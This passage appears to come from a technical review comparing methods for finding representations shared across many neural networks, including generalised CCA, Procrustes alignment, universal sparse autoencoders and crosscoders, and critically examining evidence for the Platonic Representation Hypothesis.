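Achara and colleagues say GCCA beats GPA because it can reshape each model's space and suppress whatever is specific to that model. That is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate this effect. Switching from GPA to GCCA adds 0.054 with ten languages, but it also replaces the rotations with more flexible linear maps. Since fitting the rotations jointly had hardly helped, separately fitted linear maps, or ordinary CCA for each pair, might have done as well as GCCA.

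GCCA also gives every retained direction equal variance before it looks for agreement. This step, known as whitening, can produce gains that look like the benefit of shared directions. Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026), in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, applied ordinary CCA to pairs of vision transformers and trained a linear classifier on the projected activations. For a model with 192 units, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 34.2% to between 44.7% and 44.8%, whichever of three larger models they paired it with. They describe this as distilling knowledge from the larger model. But CCA keeps all 192 dimensions here, so the projection is an invertible linear map of the small model's own activations and adds no information from the larger one. The classifier probably trained better because its inputs had equal variance.

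When CCA compares a model with a narrower one, it discards some of the wider model's directions. Lewis and colleagues cut a 768-unit model to the 384 directions it shared best with a smaller model, and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.1%. Keeping the first 384 principal components instead gave 68.4%. Some of the gain may also be due to whitening. On Caltech-101, an image dataset with very uneven class sizes, the CCA projection lowered accuracy. In the language test, fitting GPA to whitened activations would show how much of GCCA's lead comes from whitening.

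### Pulling the models towards their average

GCPA corrects the shared space in four steps.

1. Fit GPA, and scale each rotated activation to length one. Call the result û for a given model and input.
2. For each input, average û over the models and scale the average to length one. This is the consensus direction c.
3. Train a small neural network Δ, the same one for every model, and define the corrected position T(û) as û + Δ(û), scaled to length one.
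4. During training, minimise 1 − ⟨T(û), c⟩ plus a penalty λ max(0, 1 − ⟨T(û), û⟩ − τ). The first part rewards agreement with the consensus. The penalty applies only when a point has moved further than the tolerance τ.

At test time the network receives only one model's activation, so it must have learned from the training inputs in which direction the consensus tends to lie.

The correction helped in all three main retrieval tests. On the ten languages, GCPA averaged 0.502 over ten random seeds (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.505), compared with 0.487 for GCCA. In matching photographs with written and spoken captions, GCPA scored 0.550 and GCCA scored 0.521. In recognising the same person in pictures from different street cameras, GCPA ranked the right person first 17.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GCCA.

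GCPA changes the shared space substantially, despite the penalty. For the ten language models, the number of principal directions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 518 to 321 after the correction. The 25 leading directions before the correction and the 25 after it overlapped by at most about 0.05.

This training is designed to move the models' activations towards a common target, so agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the models agreed beforehand. High agreement can also be uninformative, because a network that sent every input to the same point would make the models agree perfectly. Retrieval is a better test because it also requires different inputs to stay apart. In an experiment with five image models and five text models, the average cosine between matching items rose from 0.287 under GPA to 0.486 under GCPA, an increase of about 70%. Correct retrievals rose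 only from 60.1% to 64.0%, so most of the extra agreement did not help identify the right item.

### Training on the wrong pairs

All these methods rely on knowing which rows belong together. Achara and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pairings, using ten models of speech, text and photographs. They corrupted the training pairings for five of them and tested on correctly paired items. The table gives the share of correct retrievals.

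| Method | A quarter of pairings corrupted | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCPA | 34.7% | 27.1% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| GCCA | 29.6% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| GPA | 26.6% | 19.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |

GCPA stays ahead throughout, but its lead over GCCA shrinks from five percentage points to less than half a point. All three methods keep only 15% to 18% of their scores as corruption rises from 25% to 90%, so although GCPA is the most accurate, these figures don't show that it tolerates errors any better.

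The result was a little different with sentences. The researchers took groups of three languages and shuffled 75% of the training sentences in each language separately. GCCA lost more accuracy than GCPA, perhaps because its flexible maps can fit false pairings that a rotation cannot. GPA lost slightly less than GCPA on average, but GCPA still had the highest accuracy.

### A clustering test that rotation cannot improve

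Achara and colleagues also tested whether a shared space makes groups of similar inputs easier to find. They passed short user queries, each with one of 60 intents, through ten language models and clustered the activations with k-means, a standard algorithm. They scored the clusters by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true intents and about 0 for random clusters.

| Space | Adjusted Rand index |
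|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.198 |
| GPA | 0.198 |
| GCCA | 0.194 |
| GCPA | 0.300 |

They conclude that a rotation or linear projection alone does not make the intents easier to separate. For GPA, this result was certain in advance because they ran k-means on each model separately, and k-means depends only on the distances between inputs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. A fairer test would pool the activations of all ten models before clustering. Without alignment, the activations might then cluster by model rather than by intent, and GPA could show an advantage.

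GCPA does improve on GPA, but the improvement is weak evidence of what the models had in common. The correction network learned to move each model's activations towards the average of all ten, and that average may separate the intents better than any single model does. If so, each model benefits from what the others encode. A test on image models supports this explanation. A measure of how well the classes separate was 0.452 both in the original spaces and after GPA, but 0.817 after GCPA.

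### Splitting each model into shared and private parts

Once GCCA has found the common directions, the activations Xₘ of model m can be split into a shared part and a private part. The shared part, GGᵀXₘ, is what the common coordinates can predict. The private part, Xₘ − GGᵀXₘ, is the remainder, which is specific to that model.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, split representations in a related way. Their study covers 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They reduce each model to the same number of principal components, whiten it and align the models with GPA. They then score directions in the shared space with the matrix

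S_cross = average over pairs a ≠ b of (ZₐᵀZ_b + Z_bᵀZₐ)/(2(n − 1))

where Zₐ holds the aligned activations of model a. Because of the whitening, the score of a direction is the average correlation between two models along it. The r directions with the highest scores form the shared part, and the r with the lowest form the private part.

When the shared and private parts each had r dimensions, a linear classifier predicted the class of an ImageNet picture more accurately from the shared part. This result is informative because the split used no labels. The shared part also agreed better across models, which was expected because its directions were chosen for their agreement. The two parts overlap when r exceeds half of the dimensions, so only the results for smaller r compare separate parts.

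"Private" is a misleading name for directions with a low average score. In a pool of all 44 models, a direction would score only 0.18 if the 19 language models agreed on it perfectly and no other pair agreed at all. It would score the same if every pair had a correlation of 0.18. Some of the private part may therefore be shared by a whole family of models, and some may be noise.

A model's shared and private directions are not independent of each other. Shang and colleagues measured little linear dependence between them, which follows from the whitening, but substantially more when they used a non-linear kernel. For example, if one direction carries a value x that is symmetric around zero and another carries x², the two are uncorrelated even though x determines x². A model's private directions could thus encode the same content as its shared ones in another form.

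Shang and colleagues interpret the private part as each model's special capabilities, such as the fine visual detail in DINO, a self-supervised image model. To support this, they added DINO's activations to a frozen CLIP model through small trained modules. Accuracy on ImageNet, without training on its labels, rose from 67.0% to 70.2%. But they added DINO's whole representation, including the shared part, so the improvement doesn't show that the private part was responsible.

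### Five ways to align pathology models

Chanda and Madiraju's study of tissue-image models is the most direct comparison of shared-space methods. It includes both versions of GCCA and two methods that do not come from CCA, joint PCA and a shared autoencoder. Joint PCA finds the principal components of all the models' units together, then fits a regression from each model to those components. A shared autoencoder trains a neural network for each model to compress that model's activations into a common code, and a second network to rebuild the activations from the code.

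Every method mapped the models' representations into 64 dimensions. The test was to use one model's representation of a small patch of tissue to find the same patch among 5,000 candidates from another model. The results below are for models that take 224-pixel patches, at the lowest magnification.

| Method | Reduction beforehand | Right patch came first | Right patch in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
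| No alignment | 64 principal components | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPA | 64 principal components | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| SUMCOR | 128 principal components | 93.0% | 99.5% |
| Joint PCA | none | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Shared autoencoder | none | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GCCA (MAXVAR) | none | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The data were prepared differently for each method, and the ranking of the results follows those differences. GPA could use only the 64 strongest directions of each model, while GCCA could search all the directions for the 64 that matched best. Joint PCA does not maximise agreement, yet it came within about three points of GCCA. Access to each model's full set of units may therefore matter more than the choice of objective. SUMCOR's data were reduced first, and its regularisation was stronger than MAXVAR's, so its lower score doesn't show that its criterion is worse.

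GCCA achieves this accuracy but preserves fewer of each patch's original nearest neighbours than GPA does. In the study's main comparison, GPA kept 74% of them, more than any other method. When Chanda and Madiraju mapped the shared coordinates back to the original activations, GPA recovered 59% of the variance. The average cosine between two models' versions of the same patch was 0.67 with GPA and 0.96 with GCCA.

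Models can also differ greatly despite near-perfect retrieval, because retrieval only requires the shared coordinates to distinguish 5,000 patches. When Chanda and Madiraju translated activations from one model to another through a 64-dimensional shared space, the translated activations explained 39% of the variance in the second model's real activations. Translating a model's activations into the shared space and back recovered only 56% of their variance, which means that much of the loss occurred even without switching models.

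Some of the lost information mattered for diagnosis. Chanda and Madiraju trained classifiers on whole slides, using the best single model, all the models' activations joined together, or the 64 GCCA coordinates. All three inputs distinguished the main types of lung and breast cancer about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of roughly 0.95 to 0.97 (0.5 would be guessing). For predicting genetic mutations, the GCCA coordinates raised the score from about 0.55 to 0.63 for GATA3 in breast cancer and from about 0.61 to 0.69 for PIK3CA in colon cancer. They did worse than the other inputs for TP53 in lung and colon cancer, which suggests that the useful signal there lay partly in directions that the models did not share.

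## Can a joint method say which features the models have in common?

Generalised CCA (GCCA) finds directions that several models share, but a shared direction may not match anything a person would recognise. Suppose every model has one direction for dog faces and another for clouds. Both have the highest possible eigenvalue, and so does every mixture of the two. GCCA can therefore return "dog faces plus clouds" and "dog faces minus clouds", which span the same plane. A layer can also hold more features than it has units by giving them slightly overlapping directions (superposition), so no set of perpendicular directions can include them all.

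A sparse autoencoder addresses both problems. It turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. The TopK version computes

Z = TopK(W(A − b)), Â = ZD

where A holds one model's activations and W, b and D are learned. TopK keeps the K largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. Each row of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature, and there are more rows than the layer has units. Training makes Â as close to A as possible.

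Sparsity favours the unmixed features. A picture that contains a dog's face but not a second feature needs one active entry if the dictionary has a feature for dog faces, but two if it has only the sum and the difference of the two features. The argument depends on the features being rare, since inputs that contain both would favour the mixture.

### One code for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to several models. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but all the models share one list of features.

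1. Pick one model at random and encode a batch of its activations into a code Z.
2. Rebuild the activations of every model from Z, using each model's own dictionary.
3. Add up the errors over all the models.
4. Update the encoder and dictionary of the model picked in step 1.

The second step pushes each entry to stand for the same thing in every model. If entry 12 stands for dog faces when one model does the encoding, the total error is lowest when that entry stands for dog faces in the other models too.

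The researchers trained a universal autoencoder with 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models. DinoV2 learned from pictures without labels, SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned to classify ImageNet pictures. When the autoencoder reconstructed each model's activations from that model's own code, it explained 77% of the variance for DinoV2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT. Autoencoders trained separately on each model explained about 80%, 70% and 70%.

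Codes from one model also explained some of the variance in the others. When Zhu and Luo (2026) tested the method on the same three models in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, the average was only 20%. Much of what each model encodes therefore cannot be recovered from the others' codes.

### Firing entropy and co-firing

Thasarathan and colleagues used two statistics to find out which features the models share. A feature fires in a model when its entry in that model's code exceeds a threshold. Let pᵢ be model i's share of all the firings of one feature across M models. The firing entropy is

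FE = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature's normalised entropy is 1 if the feature fires equally often in every model and 0 if it fires in only one. With three models, a feature that fires equally often in two and never in the third has a normalised entropy of log 2/log 3, or 0.63.

This statistic could distinguish the two families of three models that have identical score tables. If an autoencoder recovered the underlying features, every feature in the first family would have an entropy of 0.63. In the second family, the common feature would have an entropy of 1 and the others would have an entropy of 0.

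Thasarathan and colleagues found that more than 1,000 of the 6,144 features fell in the entropy distribution's peak near 1. A second peak lies at about 0.6, where features used by two of the three models should fall. Few features had an entropy below 0.2.

Firing entropy ignores which inputs make a feature fire. Three models that each fire on a different thousand pictures would give a feature an entropy of 1. Co-firing corrects for this by counting the inputs on which the feature fires in every model:

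co-fire proportion for model i = (inputs on which all models fire) / (inputs on which model i fires)

Roughly the 100 most important features co-fired 50% to 80% of the time. The overall rates were 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DinoV2. So when a feature fires in one model, it usually fails to fire in at least one of the other two.

The researchers measured importance by energy, which is the squared length of a feature's average contribution to the reconstruction. Energy had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of co-firings, and 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-firings. They concluded that the most important features are also highly universal.

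Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If one feature fires ten times as often as another, with the same strength and co-fire proportion, it has ten times as many co-firings. Its average contribution is also ten times as large, so its energy is 100 times as high. Correlating energy with the co-fire proportion instead of the count would remove most of this effect.

Low-entropy features show what the models do not share. Some features that fired only in DinoV2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views or the corners of box-like objects. One SigLIP feature responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", which fits SigLIP's training on captions.

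### Features that separate training did not find

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and paired its features one-to-one with the universal ones. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.5. Matches covered 23% of the features for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for the ViT, compared with 0% for random vectors.

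One suggestion is that training a single autoencoder on several models discovers features that may not emerge when each model has its own. This is plausible because the joint objective rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of several models, even if they explain little of any one model's activations.

But ordinary autoencoders also fail to match one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across seeds. TopK autoencoders, the type that Thasarathan and colleagues used, depended more on the seed than an older type did.

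The two studies use different models and dictionary sizes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, two ordinary autoencoders trained on the ViT might match no better than 38%. Training a second autoencoder on each model with a new seed would provide a baseline. Without one, the low match rates are weak evidence that separate training misses real features.

Unmatched features may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that also reappeared, and each run divided these subspaces differently. Two dictionaries can therefore represent the same plane with entirely different features, which is the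 same ambiguity that affects shared directions.

The features that co-fired most also matched the separately trained features more closely. For the top 1,000, the average cosine similarity was 0.65 for DinoV2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. These are the safest candidates for features the models share, because they appear under both joint and separate training.

The joint objective could also create features that no model has. Suppose one model detects cows and another detects grass. Cows often stand on grass, so a single entry for both would help rebuild each model's activations from the other's code. That entry would often fire for both models on the same inputs without representing a concept that both contain.

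### Matching units after training

An older approach, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), looks for common features without joint training. It compares the units of an image-generating network with those of several other image models.

1. Generate 1,600 images and record how strongly each unit responds at each position.
2. For every unit in the generator, find the five most similar units in each of the other models, and do the same in the opposite direction.
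3. Keep only the pairs in which each unit is among the other's five nearest.
4. Combine the pairs that contain the same generator unit into one group, with a unit from every model.
5. Cluster groups whose generator units are similar, since several units may respond to the same thing.

Each of the ten other models is compared only with the generator, which takes ten comparisons instead of the 55 needed to compare every pair. However, this does not test whether units in the other models match one another. Two units that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same generator unit can still be uncorrelated with each other.

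*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends this approach to groups of three language models of similar size. One group contains Pythia-410M, GPT2-355M and OPT-350M, and the group with the largest models contains models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers can also match features from separately trained sparse autoencoders, rather than matching single units. This allows for features spread over many units, but any instability in the autoencoders' dictionaries carries over into the matches. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a dictionary trained jointly on four language models. For each feature, the study took the 50 places in a text where it was most active in each model. The median number of places that two models shared was 37 for the joint dictionary and 15 for features matched after training.

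### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders, which read all the models at once. For models with activations aₘ, the code is

f = ReLU(Σₘ Wₘaₘ + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activations from f. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the penalty

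λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢₘ‖

where dᵢₘ is the direction of feature i in model m.

With a universal autoencoder, researchers can encode each model's activations separately and check whether the same feature fires. A crosscoder produces one code for all the models together, so researchers instead compare the lengths of a feature's directions, one for each model. They treat the feature as shared by two models if the lengths are similar, and as exclusive to one model if the length for the other is near zero.

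Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They factored the table of direction lengths into four components, each grouping layers that tended to share features. One component covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model had a separate component from those of the two larger models. They describe all these results as preliminary.

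### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways that the crosscoder penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with a strength of 1 and its true length in one model is t. The learned length w minimises (t − w)² + λw, so the best w is t − λ/2, or zero if t is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of length 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model has learned lengths of 2.5 and 0. The crosscoder therefore assigns the feature to the chat model alone, even though the base model also contains it.

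The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of λf(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖). Two exclusive features that fire on the same inputs incur the same total penalty, λf‖d₁‖ + λf‖d₂‖, so the penalty does not favour the shared version.

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For a feature that appears exclusive to the chat model, they use least squares to find the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 if the feature is truly exclusive and near 1 if it is shared. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's errors and decoupling when applied to its reconstructions.

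In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The researchers then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of inputs. This removes the pressure to shrink directions, and representing one concept twice now uses two of a limited number of active entries. Most of the features this version labelled chat-only passed the test.

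Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Early in a response, adding the half ranked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the more useful half.

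There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a feature shared by two models reduces the error in both, which doubles its net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, shared ones take priority. Features exclusive to one model then have to combine several concepts to be included, and in practice they fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

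With ten models, a feature common to all of them could reduce the total error ten times as much as a feature found in only one. Universal autoencoders also sum errors across all the models, so the same reasoning applies to them. The proportion of dictionary features common to all the models therefore does not measure how much of each model is common.

Researchers have proposed two ways to reserve space in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. Most of the exclusive features then represented a single concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary into a shared part and a separate part for each model. The features in the separate parts are exclusive by design, but the concepts they represent may not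 be, since both models could learn the same concept in their own parts. Researchers could check for this with latent scaling.

### When each model chooses its own features

Joint training can produce agreement as well as detect it, so the best test is whether the models select the same features separately. Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE with this in mind. They used four base language models with one to two billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first found stretches of text where all four splits lined up.

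In half of the training steps, the method selects 128 of the 32,768 features using scores from all four models, with each model's scores scaled so that large activations do not dominate. In the other half, it uses the scores of one randomly chosen model. Each model's code must also reconstruct the activations of the other three.

The table gives the share of variance explained on new text. The second column shows the results when features are selected separately for each model, and the third shows the results when another model's code is used. SPARC, an earlier method, always selects features jointly for all the models during training.

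| Method | Own activations | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.831 | not applicable |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 |

The third column makes SharedSAE and SPARC look somewhat better than they are, because the calculation uses the true size of the activations being rebuilt.

When features were selected separately for each of the four models, the models had an average of 59 of their 128 features in common. Those features alone explained 72.5% of the variance. Joint selection can hide disagreement between models. Under joint selection, all four SPARC models had a median of 34 of each feature's 50 most active places in common, but under separate selection the median fell to zero. Ognev and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how much of the dictionary each model uses. For SharedSAE,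 the median fell only from 33.5 to 31.5.

Separate selection does not entirely remove the influence of training. In an earlier set-up, the researchers dropped the requirement that each model's code reconstruct the other models' activations. The codes still reconstructed their own models' activations about as well, but the median correlation between the models' activations for a feature fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Dictionaries whose features agree more or less closely across models can therefore describe those models about equally well, which supports the view that the joint objective creates some of the features it finds.

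Ognev and colleagues also counted how many models used each feature on at least 0.1% of 100,000 tokens. They found 10,776 features that all four models used, 1,650 that two or three used, and 1,144 that only one used. The rest fell below the threshold in every model. Of the features that all four models had used in a smaller sample of 20,000 tokens, 92% were still shared by all four in the larger sample, but only 22% of those that had seemed specific to one model remained so. Showing that a feature is exclusive to one model therefore takes much more data than showing that it is shared.

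Many shared features remain hard to interpret. An automatic procedure wrote one description for each feature and tested it on each model, but only 10.6% of these tests met the researchers' standard of clarity. The rate for separate autoencoders was no better, at 4% to 10%. The models may also use a shared feature differently, since scores for a feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

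### One dictionary with private parts

Zhu and Luo use one shared dictionary of feature directions for all the models, instead of giving each feature a separate direction in each model. A fixed random map first converts every model's activations to the same width. One encoder then processes them all, and a learned gate divides the encoder's output between the shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model.

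With DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT, the shared dictionary explained 54% of the variance, and both parts together explained 60%. The training loss includes the error of the shared part on its own, so training pushes as much as possible into that part. The figures therefore don't show that the models share nine tenths of what the method captures. Zhu and Luo also report that the division is sensitive to the strength of the gate's penalty, and that they have no principled way to set that strength.

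CLIP's image encoder was attached later by training a linear map into the common space and a new private dictionary. The shared dictionary explained about half the variance, and adding the private one raised this to 83%. CLIP therefore depended much more on its private dictionary than the original three models did.

### Cost and number of models

These methods have handled far fewer models than pairwise scores have. Thasarathan and colleagues trained on three models, which took about three days on one graphics processor. Lindsey and colleagues also used three at most, although they see no limit in principle apart from computing power. Their crosscoder for the 18 layers of a single model needed about twice as much computation as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive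 snapshots of one model, which are much more alike than separately trained models.

Zhu and Luo trained on up to four models, and Ognev and colleagues on up to five. The four-model SharedSAE took about four hours to train on one graphics processor.

Larger families would need much more computation. A universal autoencoder reconstructs all M models at every step but updates only one of them, so giving each model one update takes M² reconstructions, or nine for three models and 40,000 for 200. SharedSAE reconstructs every model from every other, and the alignment loss of Zhu and Luo compares every pair, so their computation also grows with the square of the number of models.

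Adding new models to a finished dictionary avoids most of this training. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of their four models, froze the features and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. This took under 50 minutes, and the new model's reconstructions explained about 98% as much variance as those from an autoencoder trained on that model alone. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a dictionary trained on four language models reconstructed a fifth, OLMo, with a smaller error than it did any of the original four. However, the error was measured inside the shared space, so it excludes what is lost when OLMo's activations are mapped into that space.

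A frozen dictionary can show which of its features a new model also has, but it cannot reveal a feature that the original models lack, even if every model added later has it.

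## Are networks converging on one representation, and can pairwise scores show it?

The jointly trained dictionaries described above have covered at most five models. Claims about much larger families rest on pairwise scores. The best known comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as shadows of the world, and holds that larger models recover more of the world behind them.

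### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between pairs of models. For each input, they listed the ten other inputs that each model places closest to it and calculated the share common to both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

They first compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve, counting a task as solved if a network reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Networks that solved more tasks overlapped more with one another. However, 49 of the 78 shared one small design and one training objective but differed in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Some of the variety among weaker networks may therefore reflect differences in their training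 images.

The second test compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The image network processed the picture and the language model the caption, so corresponding rows of the two representation matrices came from the same picture and caption. The researchers didn't know which layers should correspond, so they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, and better image networks also scored higher. The highest score was about 0.16, so an average input shared 1.6 of its ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

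They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They consider CKA too strict for this purpose because it also compares how models position unrelated items relative to each other. When they restricted CKA to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank.

They also give a theoretical argument for convergence. Suppose the world consists of discrete events, and every picture or sentence preserves all the information about its event. A model f that learns to tell observations that occur together from random pairs then ends up with

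⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + constant

where P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together. The right-hand side is the same for pictures and sentences, because both record the same events, so both models arrive at the same similarity table. Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the information that the two kinds of data share to limit how far models can agree. In their experiments, longer captions did raise the overlap.

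### From high scores to one common structure

Going from these scores to the hypothesis takes five inferences:

1. The scores rise because the models represent the inputs more similarly, and not because larger models score higher by chance.
2. Models that agree on neighbours also agree on the rest of the representation.
3. What pairs of models share is common to all of them.
4. The rise will continue until the models agree fully.
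5. The common structure reflects reality, rather than quirks of similar training data.

The third inference fails, as it did for the two families of three models with identical score tables, because pairwise overlap doesn't determine how much all the models share. Suppose three models each list ten neighbours of a picture, and each pair of lists has two entries in common. Every pair then has an overlap of 0.2, whether the same two pictures appear in all three lists or no picture appears in all three. As with shared directions, three lists are certain to have a common entry only if their pairwise overlap is above one half, and 0.16 is far below that. Counting the neighbours that appear in every model's list would test this inference directly, using the same activations.

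Similarity scores cannot settle the fifth inference either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this limit to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to foxes seen at dusk, correlations alone cannot establish whether it represents dogs or "dogs or foxes at dusk". Two models could agree because both learned the same misleading regularity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what representations are supposed to converge to.

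Tests of function provide another kind of evidence for convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) used a simple map to stitch together models that predict how a visual environment will change. Planning performance was preserved for several pairs of high-quality models, although architecture limited the effect. This is evidence that the shared structure is usable, but the models were again compared only in pairs.

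### Calibrating the scores against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested the first inference in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They identify two reasons why larger models could score higher without being more alike. One is width, which inflates CKA when there are few inputs. In these comparisons, the number of dimensions ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. The other is depth, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to take the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the highest score will tend to be greater for the deeper models by chance alone.

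Their correction compares each result with what the same procedure gives for mismatched inputs:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in all its layers, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and let τ be the value that only 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

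They applied this to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Calibrated RBF CKA with a small σ, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly share the same neighbours for each input, but not the same distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because identical geometry implies identical neighbours, but not the reverse. With a remaining correlation of 0.45, the evidence for global convergence is much weaker than before,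 but this does not show that the models diverge.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that it can. When the inputs are shuffled, the expected CKA of two layers is

√(D_A D_B)/(n − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. The threshold τ for a maximum therefore follows the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the best match between the models lies elsewhere.

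Suppose a pair of small models has a maximum score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of larger models has a maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the smaller pair now scores higher. But if the layers that produced the 0.40 have a threshold of only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.33, and the larger pair would score higher again. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

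Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA score, averaged over image networks.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

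Their own results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to show a significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers had not expected.

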